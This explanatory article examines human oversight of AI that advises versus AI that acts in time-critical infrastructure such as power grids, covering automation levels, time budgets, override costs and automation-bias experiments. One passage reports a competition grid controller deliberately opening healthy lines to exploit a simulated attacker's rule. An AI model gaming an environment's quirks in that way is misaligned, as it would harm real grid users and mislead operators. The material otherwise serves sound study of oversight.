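# Human Oversight of AI That Advises and AI That Acts in Time-Critical Systems

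## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising

Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure means watching an AI system that helps run an essential service and stepping in when the system goes wrong. Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would endanger life, safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. The companies that run these services can use AI in two ways. Decision-support AI predicts, warns or recommends, while a person decides and carries out the action. Autonomous AI selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The same software could often do either job, but the people in charge must do very different things in each case.

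The electricity grid shows the difference well because researchers have built both kinds of tool for the same problem, a transmission line that carries too much current.

### One overloaded line, two versions

A transmission grid carries high-voltage electricity from power stations to towns and factories. Operators staff its control room 24 hours a day and monitor the grid mainly through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) describes SCADA as a system that gathers voltages, currents and circuit breaker positions, and lets operators act remotely. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written from inside the French transmission company RTE, describes operators as highly trained engineers who watch dozens of screens, look for remedies mostly by hand and from experience,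 and check each remedy in a simulator before using it.

Electricity spreads over the whole network according to physics, so when a storm takes out one line, the others pick up its share. Each line has a thermal limit, the current above which it overheats. Suppose that after the storm a neighbouring line is at 105 per cent of its limit. The operator can ask power stations to produce more or less, draw on batteries, or trim consumption by a few per cent. The operator can also change how the current divides by switching, which means opening or closing a line, or regrouping the connections inside a substation between two busbars (the metal bars on which lines and generators meet). Engineers proposed switching as a remedy for overloads as early as 1980, according to the review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026). Switching is quick, whereas starting a power station can take hours, but the number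 of options makes it hard to choose one. Ten connections and two busbars allow 2^10 = 1,024 arrangements in a single substation, half of them mirror images of the other half.

Meanwhile, the overloaded line can stay in service only for a limited time. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid model in which a line trips (its protection disconnects it) once the overload has lasted longer than a set time, or immediately if the loading passes a higher threshold. Its current then moves to other lines and may overload them too, which can turn a local problem into a blackout.

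In the advising version, an AI tool searches the possible switching actions and shows the operator a ranked list. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrates this with AlphaZero, a machine-learning search method best known for playing chess and Go. The operator picks an action from the list and simulates the resulting currents. The switching happens only after the operator is satisfied and confirms it. The operator can ignore the list if they distrust it, but if they are busy with another fault, the line stays at 105 per cent.

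In the acting version, nobody confirms the controller's actions. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built such a controller for a competition on a simulated grid with 118 nodes. Its decision rule combines simplified power-flow formulas, optimisation and simulation, and is not learned. The simulated grid advances in five-minute steps. When the forecast loading is high, the controller draws up candidate actions: regroupings from a stored library, up to three line openings, and changes to generators, storage and renewable output. It simulates the next ten minutes for each candidate, assuming it takes that action once and then does nothing more. Overloads count heavily against a candidate, and more heavily as a line gets closer to tripping. Wasted renewable energy and costly changes to generators also count against it. The controller then applies the best candidate it has found, or a combination of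 several, or nothing if no candidate is clearly better and the forecast loading is tolerable.

The controller kept the grid running to the end of 189 of 208 test scenarios. The competition deliberately inflicted outages, so this result cannot be used to estimate how often such a controller would fail in service. But the failures mean someone would have to be ready for the cases it cannot handle.

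Some details of this controller matter more to a supervisor than its score. Its ten-minute simulations leave out unannounced outages, so an operator who can see a storm moving towards the next line knows something that the controller's forecast omits. The competition's rules also block further switching of a line or substation for three steps, or fifteen minutes, after each action, so an operator who disagreed with a switching action would have to wait to reverse it or find another remedy. The controller also sometimes takes healthy lines out of service on purpose, because the competition's simulated attacker starts no new attack in a region where one of its target lines is already out. This would look like a mistake on a control-room screen, and it would be one on a real grid, where no attacker follows that rule. A supervisor could judge whether it was a mistake only by knowing why the controller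 had opened the line.

The argument for letting an AI system act is mostly about speed. *Tutorial on Congestion Control in Multi-Area Transmission Grids* (2023) describes manual and semi-automated methods as unsuited to the grid's new tasks and gives the ideal interval between control actions as a few seconds. It also cites an estimate by RTE that real-time control could save billions of euros over a decade if it makes new or reinforced lines unnecessary. Marot and colleagues, at RTE, nevertheless reject a fully autonomous grid. They argue that only people can today supply the coordination, responsibility and explanations that such a system needs, and that operators who lean on persuasive recommendations may lose the expertise that everyone depends on when the tool fails. The second worry also applies to AI that only advises. Neither source tests its claim by experiment, and the two do not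 strictly conflict, since a company can automate the corrections needed every few seconds and leave larger decisions to people.

### Where AI sits among the machines

The equipment discussed here is operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term for programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Examples include industrial control systems, transport systems and building automation. In office computing, by contrast, a wrong output does not by itself open a breaker or a valve.

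Engineers often classify operational technology (OT) using the Purdue Model, whose levels run from the physical process up to the office. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, use the model in joint guidance with seven partner bodies to show where AI is used. The model fits factories better than power grids, but we can still trace the example of the overloaded line through its levels.

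Level 0 holds the field devices, such as the sensors that measure the line's current and the breakers that can open the line. Level 1 holds local controllers, such as the remote terminal unit in a substation, which passes readings up and commands down. Level 2 is local supervision and includes SCADA and the operators' screens. Level 3 is supervision of a whole site or region and includes historians, which are databases of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

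AI can be used at most of these levels. Some local controllers at level 1 already run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. At level 2, models check for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. At level 3, the agencies place models that predict maintenance needs and make recommendations to operators. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typically confined to the business networks. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid company ERCOT, presents machine learning as decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations so that they can decide faster in critical moments.

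AI systems at the same level can either advise or act. The recommender and the controller in the line example need much the same data and could run on the same server. But the recommender's output stops at a screen until a person sends it on, while the controller's output goes straight to the breakers. CISA and ASD's ACSC make a similar distinction between passive systems, whose recommendations can go through an existing change-management process, and active systems, which directly influence control. They urge caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

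Power grids already use machines that act without human approval. The protection that trips an overloaded line does so automatically, following a fixed rule that involves no machine learning. An engineer can state before a storm at what loading, and after how long, each line will trip, so a supervisor has to check that the rule is still right. When a controller chooses among thousands of switching actions, nobody can write down in advance which one it will choose on a given afternoon. This is true whether it learned its rule from data or, like the controller above, runs a new search every five minutes. Its supervisor therefore has to judge each choice or trust the choices without reviewing them individually.

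### From advice to unsupervised action

People who write about oversight usually name three arrangements. With a human in the loop, no action happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person watches and can stop or override it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts within set limits and nobody watches in real time. These terms mark parts of a continuum, and the clearest way to tell points on it apart is to ask what happens to the overloaded line if the operator does nothing.

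| Arrangement | What the AI system does | If the operator does nothing | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Lists switching actions; the operator carries one out by hand | The line stays overloaded | In the loop |
| Action after approval | Prepares a switching action and carries it out once the operator confirms | The line stays overloaded | In the loop |
| Action unless vetoed | Announces a switching action and carries it out when a countdown ends | The switching happens | On the loop |
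| Action under supervision | Switches at once and displays the result | The switching stands | On the loop |
| Action unsupervised | Switches within set limits and keeps a log | The switching stands, and nobody looks until later | Out of the loop |

In the first two rows, a person's failure to respond can deprive the grid of a remedy it may have needed, whereas from the third row on it can let a wrong action go ahead. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI-driven robots and other systems in infrastructure, also treats this boundary as the crucial one, because a person who approves an action takes part in the decision, while a person who can override it supervises a decision already under way. The paper recommends leaving millisecond load balancing to machines, because people are too slow for it, and requiring human approval for high-consequence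 steps such as restoring service after an outage. It adds a fourth arrangement, human in command, in which people set goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds and the AI works within them. This is more a condition for all the arrangements than a further step in the range, since somebody has to set the limits even for a system that nobody watches.

The name of an application does not determine which of these labels fits it. Sharma and Pursiainen classify predictive maintenance (forecasting which machine will need repair) as human on the loop, meaning the AI does it while a person stands by. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a predictive maintenance system that can only read plant data and produces recommendations, so it only advises. Both classifications can be right for different installations, because the label depends on what the particular system can do.

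A tool can also switch between advising and acting. *The Concept of the Deep Learning-Based System "Artificial Dispatcher"* (2018) proposed a deep-learning grid controller with both a "dispatcher advisor" mode and a closed-loop mode that acts without operator verification. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal in which an AI agent sends the operator an alarm in advance whenever its confidence in its own action is low. These alarms would change the operator's role from one hour to the next, and the scheme depends on the accuracy of the confidence estimate.

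AI systems also differ in how they advise operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also report on GridOptions, which they describe as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. It presents evidence for and against several options, rather than a single recommendation that the operator can only accept or reject. This is meant to make operators use their own expertise instead of blindly following the tool or dismissing it.

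### What overseeing consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, an interdisciplinary preprint by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given the job to particular people and trained them for it, so a person's presence alone does not count as oversight. These people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

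On this account, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available in time and the person notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires that the person has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that some useful action is feasible at that moment. In the acting version of the line example, the controller's last switching action must appear on a screen, and the operator must pick it out from everything else on display, realise that it has made matters worse, and have permission to stop the controller. A workable remedy must also still be available on the grid. If any one of these conditions is missing, the others are not enough. For example, the fifteen-minute block on repeated switching could prevent an operator who had done everything else right from fixing the problem.

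Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm, such as when the control-room operator rejects a switching action. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and leads to retraining or redesign. For example, an engineer who reviews a month of logs might find that the tool does badly whenever wind output is high. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, such as when a compliance officer orders changes to a model. A system that nobody watches in real time can still have the other two layers, so "out of the loop" need not mean without oversight. But those layers mostly prevent future accidents and are too slow to help when a line is already overloaded.

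The layers consist of roles, and one person can fill several. An operator who receives advice is both a user, who is solving the overload, and an overseer, who is checking the tool. When the AI acts, the operator is only an overseer. Losing the user role matters because operators learn the state of the grid while trying out candidate solutions in a simulator. If they only watch, they have to learn it some other way before anything goes wrong.

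The framework organises the problem but is not evidence that oversight works. Its developers applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and report that this clarified who was responsible for what. They did not measure whether it helped people catch more errors, and none of the cases involved a power grid.

When an AI system advises, the person overseeing it must be able to tell a good switching action from a plausible bad one and notice when the tool has missed the overload altogether. When the system acts, the person must instead be able to notice trouble that nobody has pointed out, understand it, and stop or correct the system. In both cases the person has to do this within the time budget, which is the interval between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which an intervention still prevents harm. For the line at 105 per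 cent, that interval ends when the protection trips the line.

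## What theory says about time, workload and the value of an override

Most theory about supervising machines was developed for automation that used no machine learning, such as autopilots, process plants and remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Much of it also applies to AI, because it concerns how fast people can think, how long they can pay attention and what they forget when they stop practising.

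### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how much of that work a computer could take over. In the usually cited version of their ten-level scale of automation, the computer offers no help at level 1, lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 on, it acts without waiting. It always informs the person at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

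The recommender for the overloaded line belongs at about level 3, and the controller belongs at level 7 if it displays every switching action. But a single level can't describe a machine that does nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer sets the level of automation separately for each.

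In both versions of the line example, the machine gathers the measurements and forecasts the loadings. The recommender then helps the operator choose a remedy but leaves the switching to the operator, while the controller chooses the remedy and does the switching itself. A company could also buy a tool that only shows which lines are about to overload and leaves the operator to find the remedy, which takes longer but keeps the operator in practice. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to compare such combinations mainly by how they affect people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills.

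Critics object that levels describe who does what, but not much about how the human and the machine work together. For example, one level 7 controller might show its plan ten minutes ahead and accept an instruction to leave a line alone because a storm is coming, while another displays each switching action after the event. The first would be much easier to supervise, although both are at the same level. David Kaber, a human-factors researcher, also questioned the evidence behind the models and their usefulness to designers. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed, accepting that models based on how people process information may not describe operators in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what happens in real workplaces.

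The best defence of levels of automation is that they help people specify what a system may do without approval. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and a grid company has to make that decision whatever psychologists conclude about operators. It must specify, for example, whether the controller needs approval before it opens a breaker. Levels are much less useful for predicting whether the operator will catch a mistake.

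In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) propose describing AI agents that run operations in more detail, along six dimensions: which actions the system can take, whether it can commit to them alone, how quickly it acts, how people can override it, how strongly one action constrains later ones, and how tight its limits are. The framework is conceptual, and they have not shown that it improves oversight. But unlike a level, it captures that the grid controller acts every five minutes and that each switching action blocks another on the same equipment for fifteen minutes.

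### What automation leaves for the person

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants, with examples from aircraft. Designers often see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that designers could not automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Automating the easy tasks also removes the practice that the operator needs for the hard ones.

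Bainbridge describes this loss in both manual skill and knowledge. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so a veteran who has only monitored for years may handle the process like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire them.

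The operator also needs a current picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build one up. A person who has to take over from a machine at once has no time to do this and must act on very little information. Yet a takeover usually happens because something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal.

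Operators cannot reliably catch an automatic system's errors by monitoring it. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happens on it. The system therefore needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than people, the operator cannot check in real time whether each decision is correct, only whether the results look acceptable.

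Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, describe a related problem called the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more reliable, people watch it less closely and become less able to step in. Bainbridge had concluded from the same pattern that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

AI that only advises avoids some of these problems but not all. Bainbridge argues that people react more slowly when they follow advice than when they work out the steps themselves, and that following advice gives them no practice in thinking. She also mentions a study in which computer help made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer.

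Some of her evidence favors automation, though. In one pair of comparisons, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots reported planning further ahead in an emergency when they were using the autopilot, presumably because it freed them to think. So a controller that handles routine overloads could help an operator dealing with a substation fire, but it could also leave that operator badly prepared to take over when it fails.

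### The time budget

A person can prevent harm only if four steps fit into the time available:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ time budget

In the overloaded line example, with invented figures, the protection will trip the line after 15 minutes. The operator needs 1 minute to notice the overload, 4 to understand it, 3 to choose and simulate a remedy, and 2 to carry it out. That totals 10 minutes and leaves 5 for the remedy to take effect, so a power station that needs 8 minutes to change its output would be too slow.

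A good recommender shortens the deciding step, although reading and checking its list uses up some of the time saved. A controller that acts spares the operator all four steps as long as it works. If it fails, the operator may start out understanding the grid less well than someone who had been working on it. If understanding then takes 10 minutes instead of 4, the total rises to 16 minutes and the line trips.

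Average times can mislead. If understanding takes 4 minutes in nine cases out of ten and 10 minutes in the tenth, the average total of 10.6 minutes looks safe, but one overload in ten would still end with a tripped line. A company has to test the time budget against its slow cases, such as a night shift with two faults at once.

A fall in grid frequency leaves no room for any of this. Alternating current in Europe runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation, because the generators slow down. Engineers estimate the initial rate of fall as

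rate = 50 × missing power ÷ (2 × H)

Here the missing power is a fraction of the capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply full output. Suppose the grid suddenly loses 5 per cent and H is 4 seconds. The frequency falls at 50 × 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.31 hertz per second. If the grid begins to disconnect customers at 49 hertz, it will do so in about 3.2 seconds unless an automatic system responds first. Saghafian and colleagues cite a figure of about 27 seconds for people in automated cars to recover from another task before taking over. That figure may not apply exactly to control rooms, but no plausible correction would reduce it to three seconds.

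Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Manual shutdown works when the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while finding out what is happening. When the time available falls between these two cases, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought. If the emergency calls for more actions than a person can complete in time, a machine must do some of them.

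Grid tasks span this range. Protective relays, which detect a short circuit and signal a breaker to open, work in fractions of a second. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise leave millisecond load balancing to machines. Stopping a fall in frequency takes seconds. Congestion (overloaded lines) usually develops over minutes, and the simulated controller described earlier worked in five-minute steps. But the 2023 tutorial on congestion control gave a few seconds as the ideal interval between actions.

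The difference matters because a company partly chooses how long its operators have to respond to congestion. They have minutes if it keeps spare capacity on its lines. Running the lines closer to their limits and relying on fast automatic correction may save the cost of new lines, but then an operator can no longer take over in time when the correction fails.

### How much one person can review

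A reviewer may have enough time to check each recommendation alone but not all of them as they arrive. If a tool makes 20 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes 2 minutes, reviewing takes 40 minutes of each hour, or 67 per cent of the reviewer's time. At 40 recommendations an hour, it would take 80 minutes. The reviewer can check at most 30, so ten are waiting after the first hour and the next one to arrive waits 20 minutes, by which time the overloaded line would have tripped.

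Trouble begins well before the reviewer runs out of time, because recommendations do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the reviewer takes them in order, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = checking time × workload ÷ (2 × (1 − workload))

At 20 cases an hour, the workload is 0.67 and the average wait is 2 minutes. At 27 an hour, the workload is 0.9 and the average wait is 9 minutes, even though the reviewer can in theory still keep up. The operator in the line example had only 5 minutes to spare. A storm would make waits longer than the formula gives, because it causes many overloads at once.

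The same arithmetic applies to a system that acts. If the five-minute controller acted at every step, an operator who examined each action for 2 minutes would spend 24 minutes an hour doing so. One person could keep up with two such controllers but not three.

People may try to check every AI output even when they don't have time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked student answers that a language model had graded. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure how many grading errors each approach caught.

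A company can reduce its reviewers' workload by letting software choose which outputs they see. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, discuss a method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it; otherwise a person chooses from the set. Research found that people decided more accurately on certain tasks when they could choose only from that set. But nobody reviews a wrong answer when it is the only one in the set, so the company has to find those mistakes another way, for instance by checking a random sample later.

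### When an override is worth having

Overseers also make mistakes. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. The overseer catches 8 of the 10 but also rejects 5 per cent of the 990 correct outputs, which is 49.5. That makes 57.5 overrides, of which only 8, or about 14 per cent, are justified.

This does not mean that the person should stop. Oversight prevents 8 errors at the price of 49.5 needless overrides, so it pays if an error costs more than 49.5 ÷ 8, or about 6.2 times as much as a needless override, leaving aside the person's salary. On a power grid a wrong action that starts a blackout would easily pass that test. In a task where errors are cheap to repair, it might not. More generally, oversight pays if

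cost of an error ÷ cost of a needless override > f × (1 − p) ÷ (c × p)

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of errors the person catches, and f the share of correct outputs the person rejects.

| Change to the example | Justified overrides | An error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 6.2 needless overrides |
| The person catches all 10 errors | 17% | 5.0 needless overrides |
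| The person rejects only 1% of correct outputs | 45% | 1.2 needless overrides |
| Only 1 output in 1,000 is wrong | 2% | 62 needless overrides |

The person in this example would help far more by rejecting fewer correct outputs than by catching the last two errors. The same person becomes less useful as the AI improves. When only one output in a thousand is wrong, nearly every override is a mistake, and oversight is worthwhile only where an error would do great harm.

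Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly difficult aims for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it accurately enough that overseer and system together do better than either would alone. Catching 8 errors out of 10 seems to meet the second aim, but whether it also meets the third depends on how much harm the 49.5 needless overrides do.

A needless override usually does less harm when the system advises than when it acts. An operator who rejects a good recommendation usually loses a few minutes and may settle for a slightly worse remedy. Reversing a good switching action brings the overload back, and the operator may then have to wait before switching the same equipment again. Overriding an error also prevents less harm when the system acts. Rejecting bad advice prevents the whole error, but a controller's bad action has already begun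 to do damage when the operator stops it. If stopping it prevents only half the error's harm, an error must do more than 12 times as much harm as a needless override before oversight is worthwhile.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The calculations assume that the overseer can intervene and is trying to. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough for a particular job.

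Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that does not work a pseudo-option, because it only seems to give control. An operator who receives advice normally has causal power, since nothing happens until they switch something, but they can lose it in practice if the recommendation arrives so late that they only have time to accept it. When the system acts, someone has to build in causal power. The controller needs a stop command that works within the time budget, and the grid needs a safe state or simpler mode of control to fall back on once the operator stops the controller.

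The person must also have epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. To judge advice, an operator needs some view of the problem that does not come from the tool. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who see a machine's answer first tend to notice the evidence that fits it. Designers can make operators think for a while before deciding, or show the answer only after operators have formed their own, but on the overloaded line that delay would use up some of the 5 spare minutes. To oversee a controller, the operator must instead know what it has just done, what it is likely to do next and why.

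Exhaustion and boredom can both destroy self-control, the ability to decide on an action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Boredom is mainly a danger with systems that act, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that choosing more conscientious staff will not solve the problem. With systems that advise, the greater danger is that a stream of recommendations will wear the reviewer out.

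The remaining condition, fitting intentions, requires the person to want to reduce the risk. With an advisory tool, the operator's roles as user and overseer can conflict, for example when a proper check would delay work the operator's manager is waiting for. An operator supervising a controller may come to see checking as pointless after months without an error. Rules about accountability can make either problem worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output pass if they think they could not justify rejecting it. In the example above, 86 per cent of overrides would look unjustified afterwards, so an operator whose manager counted these would soon learn to stop overriding the system.

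Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this view. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt that they knew less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These findings concern feelings of responsibility and do not show who would have prevented the crash. They are still relevant to a danger that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which an organisation makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An operator who must answer for a controller that acts within three seconds is in that position.

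## Experiments on operators who receive AI advice

In principle, an operator who receives advice can reject every bad recommendation and notice every problem the tool has missed. By the 1990s, psychologists were testing how often people manage this, using flight simulators and decision aids without machine learning. Later experiments have used AI, including some that researchers from the Politecnico di Torino in Italy and their partners in Dublin ran in a simulated control room.

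### Two kinds of error

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers in two groups. The group without the computer performed better, and the magazine describes the aided group's response rate as far below that of the volunteers who relied solely on their instruments.

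An imperfect aid can lead people into two kinds of error. In an omission error, the machine fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too. In a commission error, the machine recommends something wrong and the person does it despite contradicting evidence. In the overloaded line example, an operator would make an omission error by not noticing an overload that the tool had left off its list. The operator would make a commission error by carrying out the top switching action on the list even though the simulator shows it overloading another line.

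The report *Automation* compared performance on the same events with and without an aid, and attributes at least the omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to a general tendency towards complacency. But the aid also modestly improved performance on all the events where it worked properly, so whether it helps overall depends on how often it fails. In an invented example, an operator working alone notices 95 per cent of overloads. With a tool, the operator deals with 98 per cent of the overloads it flags but notices only 60 per cent of those it misses. The tool helps overall only if it misses fewer than about 8 per cent of overloads. Even below that threshold, it could be dangerous if it tends to miss the unusual overloads that do the most harm.

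Experienced professionals make commission errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly and the most experienced about 82 per cent. When it was wrong, these figures fell to about 20 and 46 per cent, so experience reduced the errors but did not prevent them.

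People follow wrong advice for different reasons. Some do not check the other evidence, some check it and discount what they find, and some look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" hides such differences, and that the usual responses of training and new procedures do not address all the causes. Telling operators to check their instruments would help in the first case but probably not in the third.

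In a study of two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This seems plausible, since a recommendation prompts a trained person to check it, but nothing prompts a check when the tool misses a problem. Crews made no fewer errors of either kind than individuals. A company should therefore not count a second operator as an independent check if both operators watch the same tool.

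Making people accountable has an uncertain effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpit displays and tried to make some of them more accountable, which had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so a company cannot assume that a rule holding operators accountable would produce the same result. The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that were not there. An operator's honest account of what the screen showed before an incident may therefore be wrong, so the company will need logs.

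Simulated aids also fail far more often than a control-room tool should. A participant may see several failures within an hour, while an operator may use a good tool for months before it makes a serious mistake. The operator has less reason to be on guard by then, so the experiments could understate the problem. But students know less than trained operators about what the instruments should show, so the experiments could instead overstate it.

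### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Most of these experiments compare people who have an aid with people who don't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, applied a stricter test by comparing a person working with an AI against whichever of the two does better alone. They pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64.

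People usually did better with the AI's help, but they often made the AI's results worse. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when people were better at the task to begin with. When the AI was better, the combination tended to fall short of the AI alone, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong moments. The losses appeared in decision tasks, the category that includes choosing a switching action, while tasks that involved creating content showed significantly greater gains.

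This is strong evidence against the assumption that adding a human reviewer must make a good AI system safer, but weaker evidence for removing the reviewer from a power grid. An average over many ordinary cases is a poor guide to the rare case that the tool's designers did not foresee, and, as the override calculation showed, catching one very serious error can justify many needless overrides. Gaube and colleagues (2026) still cite the meta-analysis on whether a person and an AI together can outperform either alone.

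### A simulated chemical plant

The Torino experiments resemble infrastructure operation more closely than most experiments do. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 92 people who operated a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. They were shown a five-minute video and given 30 to 45 minutes of training, according to a companion paper by Amazu et al.

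The researchers divided participants into four groups. The first had paper procedures and a list of alarms in no order of priority. The second also had colour-coded alarm priorities. The third had the colour-coded priorities and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same support as the third plus the AI tool. Comparing the third and fourth groups shows the effect of adding the AI.

Each participant faced three faults, in order of difficulty:

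1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the operator had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply failed. The operator had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power until it took over.
3. A cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor. Only a worker in the field could repair it, so the operator had to keep the temperature under control for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms.

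Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe the tool. Its main part is an influence diagram, a probabilistic model that links measurements, possible faults, actions and their consequences. The researchers built it largely from the equations that govern the plant. When the readings do not fit together, such as a low nitrogen flow while the automatic control is on, the tool looks for a fault that would explain them. It then calculates the expected value of each possible action:

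expected value of an action = sum over possible faults of (probability of the fault, given the readings × value of the outcome if the operator takes that action)

The tool recommends the action with the highest expected value. When the operator has to choose a setting, the diagram gives a range, and a second component, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator), picks an exact number. For the first fault, the diagram recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the learned component suggested 5.6. If the learned number falls outside the range, the tool shows only the range. This check limits the learned component but does not protect against errors in the diagram.

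The tool's suggestions appeared on the screen in a box next to the ordinary procedures. The box showed the likely fault, sometimes before any alarm had sounded, and a shortened procedure. A button blinked whenever the suggestion changed, and the participant clicked it to acknowledge the new advice. The tool only gave advice, and the participant carried out each step by hand.

Amazu and colleagues report p-values rather than effect sizes. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. A small p-value therefore suggests that the tool had an effect but doesn't show how large it was.

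| AI group compared with the on-screen procedures group | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 (alarm flood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.15) |
| Time to recover | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Not applicable |
| Accuracy of the chosen setting | No clear difference (p = 0.20) | Better (p = 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.63) |
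| Severity of the outcome | No difference (p = 1) | Better (p = 0.004) | No clear difference (p = 0.28) |
| Share of participants who failed | No difference (p = 1) | No difference (p = 1) | No clear difference (p = 0.18) |

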